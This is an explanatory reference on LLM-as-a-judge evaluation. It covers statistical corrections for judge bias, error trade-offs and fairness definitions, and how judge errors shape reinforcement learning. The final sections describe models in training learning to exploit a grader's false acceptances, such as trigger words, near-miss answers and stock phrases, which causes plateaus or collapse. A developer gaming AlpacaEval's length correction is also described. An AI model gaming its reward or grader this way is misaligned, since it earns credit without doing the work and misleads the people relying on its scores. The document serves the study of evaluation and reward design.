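Fiedler used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The gaps in the table are Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models. PPI++ uses separate labels for each model.

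| Subject and judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

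Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but both judges scored it lower. The shared correction nearly doubled Qwen's false lead with one judge and more than doubled it with the other. Its 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant. Using the same formula with error rates measured separately for each model avoided this false significance but gave a wide interval, from −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap. It relied heavily on the labeled questions because the judge provided so little information about Gemma, and Gemma may have happened to do relatively well on those questions.

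Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically tied. Passing the check therefore doesn't make a shared calibration safe, especially when the models are close. The check also requires labels for each model, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling that sharing was meant to provide.

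### Modeling the causes of bias

The methods so far treat the judge's errors as two rates. A regression can instead estimate how much each suspected cause contributes. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed such a framework at the UK AI Security Institute, and a version appeared at ICML 2026 as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It treats each score as the result of several effects:

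tendency to score high = baseline + grader + model being graded + combination of grader and model

The grader effect measures how lenient or strict a grader is, and the model effect measures a model's quality. The effect for each combination of grader and model captures self-preference, in which a judge would score its own family's model higher than the other two effects predict. Researchers can add further terms, such as one for answer length. The regression can combine scores from many human and automated graders, and because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for every effect.

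The framework can separate a difference in threshold from other disagreement. In one example, Dubois and colleagues simulated scores in which human graders were consistently more generous than automated ones. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agreed at all, but agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average leniency. A developer who saw only the first number might have discarded a judge that needed a different threshold. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover the kinds of bias built into the data, but not how well it works on real judges.

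A regression like this needs some outside information about quality. A common shortcut is to add a term for length or formatting to a model of pairwise verdicts and subtract its effect, without using any human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't work from the verdicts alone if each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed style. If long answers keep winning, the judge may favor length or the long answers may be better. Both explanations fit every verdict equally well, so collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

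The shortcut still produces a number because the regression starts from the assumption that quality and style are unrelated. The correction helped on a dataset built to make that assumption true. Llama-3.1-8B's raw verdicts identified half of the five best answers out of 30, and its corrected verdicts identified 82%. The correction made the results worse on two other datasets, where the assumption presumably failed. It did not help the strongest judges, which had little of this bias.

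Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to check whether the correction improves the ranking on at least ten answers with trusted labels. The other is to measure the effect of style without human labels by showing the judge the same content in two styles, as in the basic test for bias. Position bias is easier to measure because a developer can show the judge any pair of answers in both orders.

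### Correcting confidence within groups

A judge can be right on average and still be biased for particular kinds of answer. If it overrates long answers and underrates short ones, the errors may cancel in the average. The ICML poster for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests measuring the error rates separately for long and short answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This becomes impractical with many overlapping groups, because each needs enough human labels.

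*Multicalibration* requires the judge's stated confidence to match the outcomes within each of many groups at once. For example, when the first answer is longer and the judge gives it an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 80% of the time. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preferences to train a program that adjusts the judge's confidence in this way. The program receives that confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and it searches for kinds of comparison in which the judge is systematically over- or underconfident.

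The paper tested the method on five sets of comparisons, with one open-weight model as the main judge. The method reduced bias by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Telling the program which comparisons belonged to each group reduced the remaining error further. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

The method needs many labels, since the program trained on about four fifths of each dataset. The largest dataset had 73,900 comparisons, and the gains were generally larger on the larger datasets. The program also uses a summary of the answers, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning what people prefer rather than from removing the judge's biases. Because the standard is human preference, a perfectly multicalibrated judge will favor long answers if people favor them regardless of their content. The guarantee is also weaker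 for rare groups, and it doesn't cover biases that the summary fails to capture.

### Limiting the effect of bias without labels

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) try to limit the influence of bias without determining which verdicts are right. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and measure how much the judge's scores move. They then pull all the scores toward a central value and add random noise. This guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 99%, that another random change of the same kind will move the set of scores by no more than a chosen amount.

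In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. But the guarantee concerns stability, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy it perfectly. Pulling scores toward the center preserves their order, so a model that ranks first because of its formatting will still rank first, by a smaller margin, unless the noise changes the order. The noise does not help meet the guarantee. The paper's formula sets a maximum amount of noise, and less noise makes the scores more useful.

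The guarantee applies only to the set of answers and the kinds of change tested, and to other changes whose effects are no larger. The paper defines the ideal judgment as the one the judge would have given without the unwanted influence, and that judgment may still be wrong. Bias-bounded evaluation can therefore show that a small difference in scores may come from formatting, but it can't make a lenient judge's scores more accurate.

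### A correct average can hide wrong verdicts

Suppose a developer corrects the lenient judge's score on 1,000 programming comments and gets exactly the right answer, 92.5%. The correction doesn't change the judge's verdicts on the individual comments.

| | Valid | Invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 888 | 56 | 6% |
| Rejected by the judge | 37 | 19 | 34% |

The corrected score gives the number of invalid comments, 75, but doesn't show which ones they are. Students would still receive the 56 invalid comments that the judge accepted. Throwing out the comments it rejected would remove about two valid ones for every invalid one.

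Recalibrating each answer's score doesn't necessarily help either. In best-of-n selection, a developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) adjusted the scores of five judges with a mapping that never reverses the order of two scores. The correlation with the reference scores across all prompts rose by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best answer, because such a mapping leaves the same answer on top, apart from ties.

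Correlation across all prompts can also overstate how well a judge chooses which answer to keep, because some of it comes from detecting which prompts tend to get good answers. For GPT-5.2, the correlation was 0.87 across all prompts but 0.70 among answers to the same prompt, and only the second figure is relevant to that choice.

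## Is it true that bias can only be traded and never removed?

This is only partly true. A developer can remove some biases without creating others, for example by showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders. But unless a judge gets better at telling good answers from bad ones, it can make fewer false acceptances only by making more false rejections. Some definitions of an unbiased judge also contradict each other.

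### The claim in its strongest form

On one view, every judge has some bias, and a developer can only choose which one. For example, a judge that gives weight to length will overrate long answers that are bad. If it ignores length, it will underrate some good answers, because longer answers are sometimes more complete. Telling the judge to give length less weight therefore moves errors from one group of answers to another. On this view, people can't say what the right weight is, because they have tastes of their own.

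This combines four separate claims:

- At a fixed level of discrimination, fewer false acceptances mean more false rejections.
- Different definitions of equal treatment conflict with one another.
- Correcting for a feature requires an assumption about what the feature means.
- No standard is neutral.

Researchers who study judges seldom claim that bias can only be traded and never removed. Zhao and colleagues come closest. They found that instructions against citation bias can make a judge worse at detecting real differences. They tested increasingly strict prompts on three commercial models. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 often chose an answer because it displayed sources. On pairs that people mostly considered tied, where the slightly worse answer had citations, it picked that answer 50.5% of the time. Stricter prompts reduced this rate to zero.

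The same prompts made judgments worse on 100 other pairs, in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. When instructed to put correctness first, it chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. With the strictest prompt, it chose the complete answer only 11% of the time. The strictest prompt required ties, which partly explains that drop, but the smaller drop under the milder prompt is a real loss.

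Zhao and colleagues don't conclude that this cost is unavoidable. They also tested a method that avoided most of it.

### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

Suppose a judge gives each answer a score and accepts everything above a threshold. If the developer raises the threshold, the judge may reject answers it used to accept, but it won't accept any new ones. False acceptances therefore cannot increase, and false rejections cannot decrease. This is true for any scores, as long as the judge still ranks the answers in the same order. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (Schmidt, 2013) describes the same tradeoff in experiments on human perception, where a stricter criterion lowers both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate.

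The table shows the trade-off at three levels of discrimination, calculated with the signal detection formulas given earlier. Each column gives the false rejection rates along one curve.

| False acceptance rate | d′ = 1.1 | d′ = 1.8 | d′ = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4% | 1% | under 1% |
| 50% | 14% | 4% | under 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 57% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% | 71% | 44% | 17% |

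The judges of programming feedback typically have a d′ of 1.1, the judge in this reference's first example has 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.8 had about 2.6 when it judged AI agents. Changing a judge's threshold moves it up or down its column, while improving its discrimination moves it to the right, where both error rates can fall. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, raising d′ from 1.1 to 2.6 cuts false rejections from 57% to 9%.

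Jain and colleagues found an apparent exchange of this kind among their 14 judges of programming feedback, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). But this compares different models, so it doesn't show the curve of any one judge. Their panel comes closer to showing a single curve, because the number of votes needed to reject a comment acts as a threshold. Lowering that number from a majority to four made the panel stricter. At four votes the panel's d′ is about 1.2, so the 14 judges together were hardly better than Gemini alone at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

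Even if a judge gets no better at telling good answers from bad, a developer can remove the bias from its average score by moving the threshold until the two kinds of error cancel. For the judge in the first example, that threshold works only when 60% of the answers are good. If 90% were good, it would give a pass rate of about 79%.

Discrimination limits how far a judge can reduce both kinds of error at once, but it isn't a fixed property of a model. Giving the judge a reference solution, a way to run the code or a fuller record of what an agent did can improve it. A new prompt may change discrimination, for better or worse, as well as the threshold, so a developer who makes a judge stricter should measure both kinds of error.

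### Two kinds of equal treatment

Treating long and short answers alike can mean two things. It can mean that an accepted answer is equally likely to be good in both groups, or that the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. If the share of good answers differs between the groups, a judge that accepts some bad answers can't meet both conditions.

The proof comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a program some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these claims could both be true. In the data from Broward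 County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally accurate for both must have unequal error rates.

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the formula is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

where

- p is the base rate, the share of answers in the group that are good
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted answers that are good
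- TPR, the true positive rate, is the judge's sensitivity
- FPR, the false positive rate, is its false acceptance rate.

The formula follows from the definition of PPV, the fraction of accepted answers that are good. Out of all answers in a group, the judge accepts a share p × TPR that are good and a share (1 − p) × FPR that are bad, so PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two. Chouldechova applied the formula only to defendants, but it holds for yes-or-no verdicts on any two groups, including answers of different lengths.

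For example, suppose 80% of long answers and 50% of short answers are good. Suppose also that in each group, the judge accepts 90% of the good answers, and 90% of the answers it accepts are good.

| | 100 long answers | 100 short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80 | 50 |
| Good answers accepted | 72 | 45 |
| Bad answers accepted | 8 | 5 |
| Share of accepted answers that are good | 90% | 90% |
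| False acceptance rate | 8 of 20, or 40% | 5 of 50, or 10% |

The judge is four times as likely to accept a bad answer if the answer is long. If it accepted only 10% of the bad answers in both groups, the error rates would match, but 97% of accepted long answers would be good, compared with 90% of accepted short ones. In either case, the judge counts as biased under one definition.

Making a judge's acceptances equally reliable for short and long answers can also make it reject good answers at different rates. If a judge has a d′ of 1.8 in both groups, and its thresholds are set so that 90% of the answers it accepts in each group are good, it would have to reject about 37% of the good short answers but fewer than 6% of the good long ones.

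Judges that score answers on a scale have a similar problem. A judge is *calibrated* if a given score implies the same chance that an answer is good in every group. Chouldechova describes a result by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that a calibrated judge cannot also keep both the average score of good answers and the average score of bad answers equal across groups, unless the groups have equal base rates or the judge predicts perfectly.

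A more accurate judge reduces the conflict. If sensitivity and the reliability of acceptances both rose from 90% to 99%, the false acceptance rates in the example would fall from 40% and 10% to 4% and 1%. The conflict also matters less for answers than for defendants, because a long answer has no right to equal treatment. A developer can often pick the condition that suits the task and give up the other. The choice is harder if one company's model writes mostly long answers and the verdicts determine its rank.

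### What length correction assumes

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its judge favored long answers so strongly that developers could raise a score by asking for more words. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. (This is a different team from the one behind *Skewed Score*.)

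Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × L + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ

Here θₘ and θ_b are the general quality of the model and the baseline. L is the difference in length between the two answers, scaled so that very large differences count for little more than moderate ones, and φ is the estimated effect of length for that model. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other, where γ is the instruction's difficulty. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

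The correction reduced the effect of answer length, as intended. The baseline's win rate now varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places.

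However, setting L to zero removes everything the regression attributes to length, including any real benefit of a longer answer. Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons and the regression attributes 0.4 of its log-odds to length. The corrected win rate is 61%. If half of that effect came from useful details that only fit in a longer answer, the fair figure would be about 66%, and the corrected rate would be too low because it gives the model no credit for those details. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which figure is right. The concise prompt may also have made the baseline's answers worse, in which case its corrected score should be below 50%, as it is at 41.9%.

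*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if each model wrote both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would do at equal length. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers.

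Dubois and colleagues had to protect the correction itself from manipulation. A developer could cut off a model's answers to instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the poor results to the answers' short length, and the correction would raise the model's score. To prevent this, the researchers added a mild penalty that keeps the estimated effect of length small unless the data strongly support a larger one.

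Xu and colleagues tested how much correcting for length depends on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. In simulations, the correction helped when the correlation between the two was low and did harm when it exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. Real data showed both outcomes. In one set of adversarial pairs, the longer answer was right 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. Using human labels to correct for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. In a set of machine-written summaries, the longer ones were better, and a correction made without labels lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%.

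Human labels or a comparison of longer and shorter versions of the same content can show how length affects a judge's scores. With either, it is possible to remove the unwanted part of that effect and keep the useful part.

### Is any standard neutral?

People's tastes make it harder to define an unbiased judge. In Soumik's small test, people chose the markdown version of equivalent answers 57% of the time. A judge that ignored formatting would choose it 50% of the time, so no judge can both ignore formatting and match those people's preferences.

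According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's original designers left length and style biases uncorrected because people had similar biases in the data the designers analyzed. Once developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's preference for length, probably in ways that would not have worked on people. A judge can therefore agree with people about ordinary answers but disagree with them about answers written to score well.

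Ye and colleagues tried to avoid human subjectivity by defining bias as a change of verdict after an edit that preserves the meaning. This definition requires no human votes, but it depends on the researchers' view of what should affect a verdict. For example, they edited answers to make the tone cheerful or gloomy, but a reader might reasonably prefer one tone even when the facts are the same. The definition is also incomplete, because a judge that always chose the first answer would pass any test that didn't change the order of the answers.

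Human labelers can have thresholds too. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how a team at Facebook audited automated decisions and the human labels used to train the systems behind them. They warn against treating such labels as the truth. Where a more trustworthy source is available, they use signal detection theory to estimate how much evidence the labelers required before applying a label, and whether they required more for some groups. A judge trained on strict graders' labels would look unbiased compared with those graders but too strict compared with lenient ones.

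Bias can still be reduced. A judge that chose markdown 97% of the time could move to 57% and match the people in the test, or to 50% and ignore formatting. Either change would reduce its bias by both standards. The choice of standard matters less when a mechanical check can settle the question. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on taste, although someone still has to choose the tests. When only opinions are available, better labels can show what people prefer, but not whether a judge should share those preferences.

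### Evidence against a general law

Position bias is the clearest counterexample, although it has not disappeared. Soumik found almost none in five judges, but the test used identical answers and allowed ties. Xu and colleagues required each judge to pick a winner. Their estimates imply that Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two answers it judged equally good about 80% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 72%. Both judges still identified the five best of 30 answers, although Claude's figures come from only one set of answers.

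A developer can cancel position bias in a ranking without knowing which answers are good. If every pair appears once in each order, a constant preference for the first position helps each answer equally. Because the developer sets the order, position is unrelated to quality, whereas length may be related to it. The main drawback is a second call to the judge, plus some lost verdicts if the developer counts disagreements between the two calls as ties. Swapping the order had little effect on other biases in Soumik's tests, moving style scores by at most 0.06 and length scores by at most 0.16 on a scale from −1 to +1.

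Self-criticism improved 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias in the study by Yin and colleagues. In the main experiment, however, they named only the bias under test each time, so the result doesn't show that one prompt can reduce all the biases together. In a smaller experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 definitions of all seven biases without saying which one applied. Its scores rose on five of the seven tests, by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and fell by 1 point on popular opinion and 0.2 points on formatting. If bias could only move from one form to another, we would expect larger losses to offset those gains. The gains may be overstated, though, because a judge can also score well on these tests by simply distrusting long answers and citations.

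Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the loss that strict prompts caused by using two calls. In the first, a model summarizes each answer without its citation formatting and records the conclusion, how complete the supporting evidence is and which claims lack support. In the second, the judge compares the summaries. It doesn't see the citations, so it doesn't have to ignore them. On the pairs with a real difference in quality, all five judges tested chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time and never chose the worse one because of its citations. The method costs between five and six times as much as a single call. The first call may also do part of the judging, because the summaries explicitly record missing evidence.

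Multicalibration can reduce several biases and raise accuracy too, as the results of *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* showed. The paper also proves when accuracy must rise. Suppose the original judge chose the first answer, but the adjusted confidence says that people have a 60% chance of preferring the second. If that confidence is accurate, the new verdict will be right 60% of the time and the old one 40%, a gain of 20 percentage points on such pairs. If the correction changes 10% of all verdicts in this way, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. The formal result subtracts an allowance for any remaining error in the adjusted confidence:

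gain in accuracy ≥ average of |2f − 1| over changed verdicts × share of verdicts changed − allowance for calibration error

where f is the adjusted confidence that people prefer the first answer. The adjustment has to be accurate both for pairs in which the original judge chose the first answer and for pairs in which it chose the second. When the allowance is larger than the first part, the proof guarantees nothing.

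Besides labels, the method needs information that distinguishes the affected pairs. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred in every pair, while people prefer it 60% of the time in one half of the pairs and 40% in the other. The judge is right on average but biased in each half, and a program that can't tell the halves apart can't correct the bias. In the paper's experiments, giving the program information about which answer was longer reduced the remaining length error by about a third on average.

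Multicalibration removes one kind of bias, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between kinds of equal treatment. It makes the judge's confidence equally reliable for long and short answers, but the judge's error rates on them can still differ when their base rates do.

Better training data can sometimes remove an apparent trade-off. Bakalar and colleagues describe a Jigsaw classifier that marked harmless comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". The developers added neutral comments with those words to the training data, and the classifier improved overall. The same approach might help judges that, after training against bias, treat a confident tone or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer. Their training data would need more good answers with those features.

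## Which judge errors do most harm when a model is trained against the judge?

False acceptances that the model can learn to trigger do the most harm. They can stop the model from improving or leave it far worse than before training, even if they are rare at the start. Random errors mostly slow learning. It is less clear whether false acceptances are worse than false rejections in general. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on mathematics and code, often using a mechanical check with errors added by researchers, so it applies less directly to language-model judges.

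### From verdict to reward

In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. The judge gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

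The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, four of them good. One judge makes no mistakes, and another wrongly rejects one good answer and wrongly accepts one bad answer. Both judges accept four answers, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5 under either judge. Every accepted answer gets an advantage of +1 and every rejected answer gets −1.

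| | Perfect judge | Judge with two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Bad answers accepted | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average advantage of good answers | +1 | +0.5 |
| Average advantage of bad answers | −1 | −0.5 |
| Gap between good and bad | 2 | 1 |

The model learns from the gap between the average rewards for good and bad answers. On average, a good answer earns a reward equal to the judge's sensitivity (1 − false rejection rate), and a bad answer earns a reward equal to the false acceptance rate. The gap is therefore 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate, which is Youden's J. The faulty judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 25%, so its J is 0.5, half that of a perfect judge.

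Subtracting the group average doesn't change this difference. Dividing by the standard deviation scales it by the same factor for both judges in this example.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used this result in *Rate or Fate?* to predict how training will go. If J is positive, the model improves, but more slowly when J is small. With a J of 0.5, it needs about twice as much training to reach the same point as with a J of 1. If J is 0, the reward doesn't push the model toward better or worse answers, and if J is negative, the model gets worse.

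The prediction assumes random errors, meaning the judge is as likely to misjudge one good answer as another, and one bad answer as another. A good answer may then lose its reward in one group, but similar answers earn it in others.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly delay learning, but training can stall or collapse if the judge makes errors that the model can learn to trigger.

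Rad and colleagues tested how random errors affect a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per problem, and randomly flipped the results of the programming tests. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
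|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The theory also predicts that a model trained with random errors will eventually catch up with one trained without them. These runs ended after 1,410 updates, which was too early to tell whether it would. Gupta and Joshi point out that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, or when the training method penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point.

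Models can sometimes tolerate a very high error rate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of the questions, which left J at only 0.2. According to the figures in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. When half the rewards were reversed, the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts for a J of 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.

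Qwen's result may overstate how well training works despite errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised a related model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Another study found that this model could reproduce the rest of more than half of the benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of the text, so it had probably seen them before. Some of the improvement on this benchmark may therefore have little to do with the reward.

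The harm also depends on whether errors affect individual answers or every answer to a question at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and scored it mainly by the share of tests its programs passed. Its best score averaged 0.900 without errors. The score fell to 0.891 when they reversed the results for a random 10% of groups, where a group is all the answers to one question, and to 0.864 when they reversed the results for 10% of individual answers. The paper's possible explanation is that reversing a whole group sends the update in exactly the wrong direction, but the correctly judged groups outweigh it. Reversing individual answers, it suggests, also changes which answers in a group look best. Most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs.

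A judge's accuracy still matters. In one study in the survey, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the trained model worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

An *exploitable error* is a false acceptance triggered by something the model can learn to produce, such as a word, a format or a way of arguing. If some answers happen to contain the trigger and earn a reward, training makes similar answers more likely, even if the model doesn't understand the judge or intend to deceive it.

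In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built different errors into an exact checker for problems that involved adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. They trained two models with each faulty checker and then measured the models' true accuracy.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
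| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a harmless opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word tied to a failing method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. When the judge accepted near misses or a harmless word, the models improved at first and then plateaued. Almost every answer soon earned the reward, so the models had little difference between the answers in a group to learn from.

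The word in the last row led to collapse because it usually appeared with a method that the models couldn't carry out. The models adopted the whole method instead of just inserting the word into correct solutions, and the checker rewarded them for it.

To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B separately with each of 51 short phrases as the trigger. They measured whether answers containing each phrase were better or worse than other answers to the same question. Phrases that were common at the start of training and appeared in worse answers tended to cause a collapse. Rarer phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to disappear during training. Phrases that appeared in better answers usually spread and caused a plateau.

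The checker's error rates at the start did not predict these outcomes. In one test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. It probably pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. In another test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Its J started near 0 because it rejected almost all right answers, yet Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

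A trigger also has to work reliably to do much harm. When the word that had caused the collapse earned a reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and training was almost normal.

Those errors were deliberately simple, but training against real language-model judges has produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same short stock phrase, which the judge tended to accept. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

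Some errors are systematic but hard to exploit. For example, a wrong answer in a key causes the same grading mistake every time, but the model can't make the key wrong for other questions. In one study, answer keys that contained the model's own earlier mistakes lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In another, incomplete programming tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

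The survey is stronger evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size, because the studies used different models, tasks and training budgets. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Are false acceptances worse than false rejections?

In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, false acceptances did slightly more damage than false rejections at the same J of 0.3 (14.6% of problems solved, compared with 16.0%).

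This may be because most of the model's answers were wrong. The table shows the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers in a group of eight, calculated from the formula above. Both faulty judges have a J of 0.5. A group in which every answer gets the same verdict counts as a gap of 0.

| Good answers in the group | Perfect judge | Only false rejections | Only false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
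| 2 of 8 | 2.31 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.31 | 1.06 | 1.33 |

When good answers are rare, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A judge that misses half the good answers but accepts no bad ones still rewards only good answers, while a judge that accepts many bad answers can reward more bad answers than good ones. When good answers are common, false rejections do more harm, because they make it hard to tell the few bad answers from the many good ones. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that late in training, when most answers are good, a model improves faster if its judge makes no false rejections.

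The arithmetic experiment partly supports this explanation. When errors were random and J was 0.5, OLMo reached 87.4% with false acceptances and 80.0% with false rejections, as expected for a model that became right most of the time. But Qwen also became right most of the time, and it did slightly better with false rejections.

Correcting false rejections can also help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected many correct answers because of their notation or format, so the model being trained received no credit for them. Using a small language model to recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

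Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates, but they explain that they can't tell from these runs which error is worse. They applied each error to a whole group of answers at once, so a false acceptance made every answer in the group pass and a false rejection made every answer fail. In both cases all the rewards in the group were equal, and the model could learn nothing about correctness from them. Swapping the two rates would therefore have made no difference to what the model could learn, apart from small effects of a formatting penalty.

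Whether a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers matters more when the model can change its behavior in response. A model can often avoid systematic false rejections by changing the format or language of its answers, and it is then rewarded only for correct work. But if it can exploit false acceptances, it can earn the reward without doing the work.

### How a small bias grows during training

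A small bias may barely affect a one-off evaluation. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and a judge scores seven of them 0.60 and the eighth 0.61 because it sounds more confident. The bias raises the model's average score by about 0.001.

In training, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is also tiny here, so the confident answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the judge had added 0.10 for confidence instead of 0.01. When answers are otherwise equal, even a very small bias determines the whole update. Differences in quality or random variation in the scores would dilute the effect, but the bias would still push in the same direction in every group. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, a smaller bias has a smaller effect.

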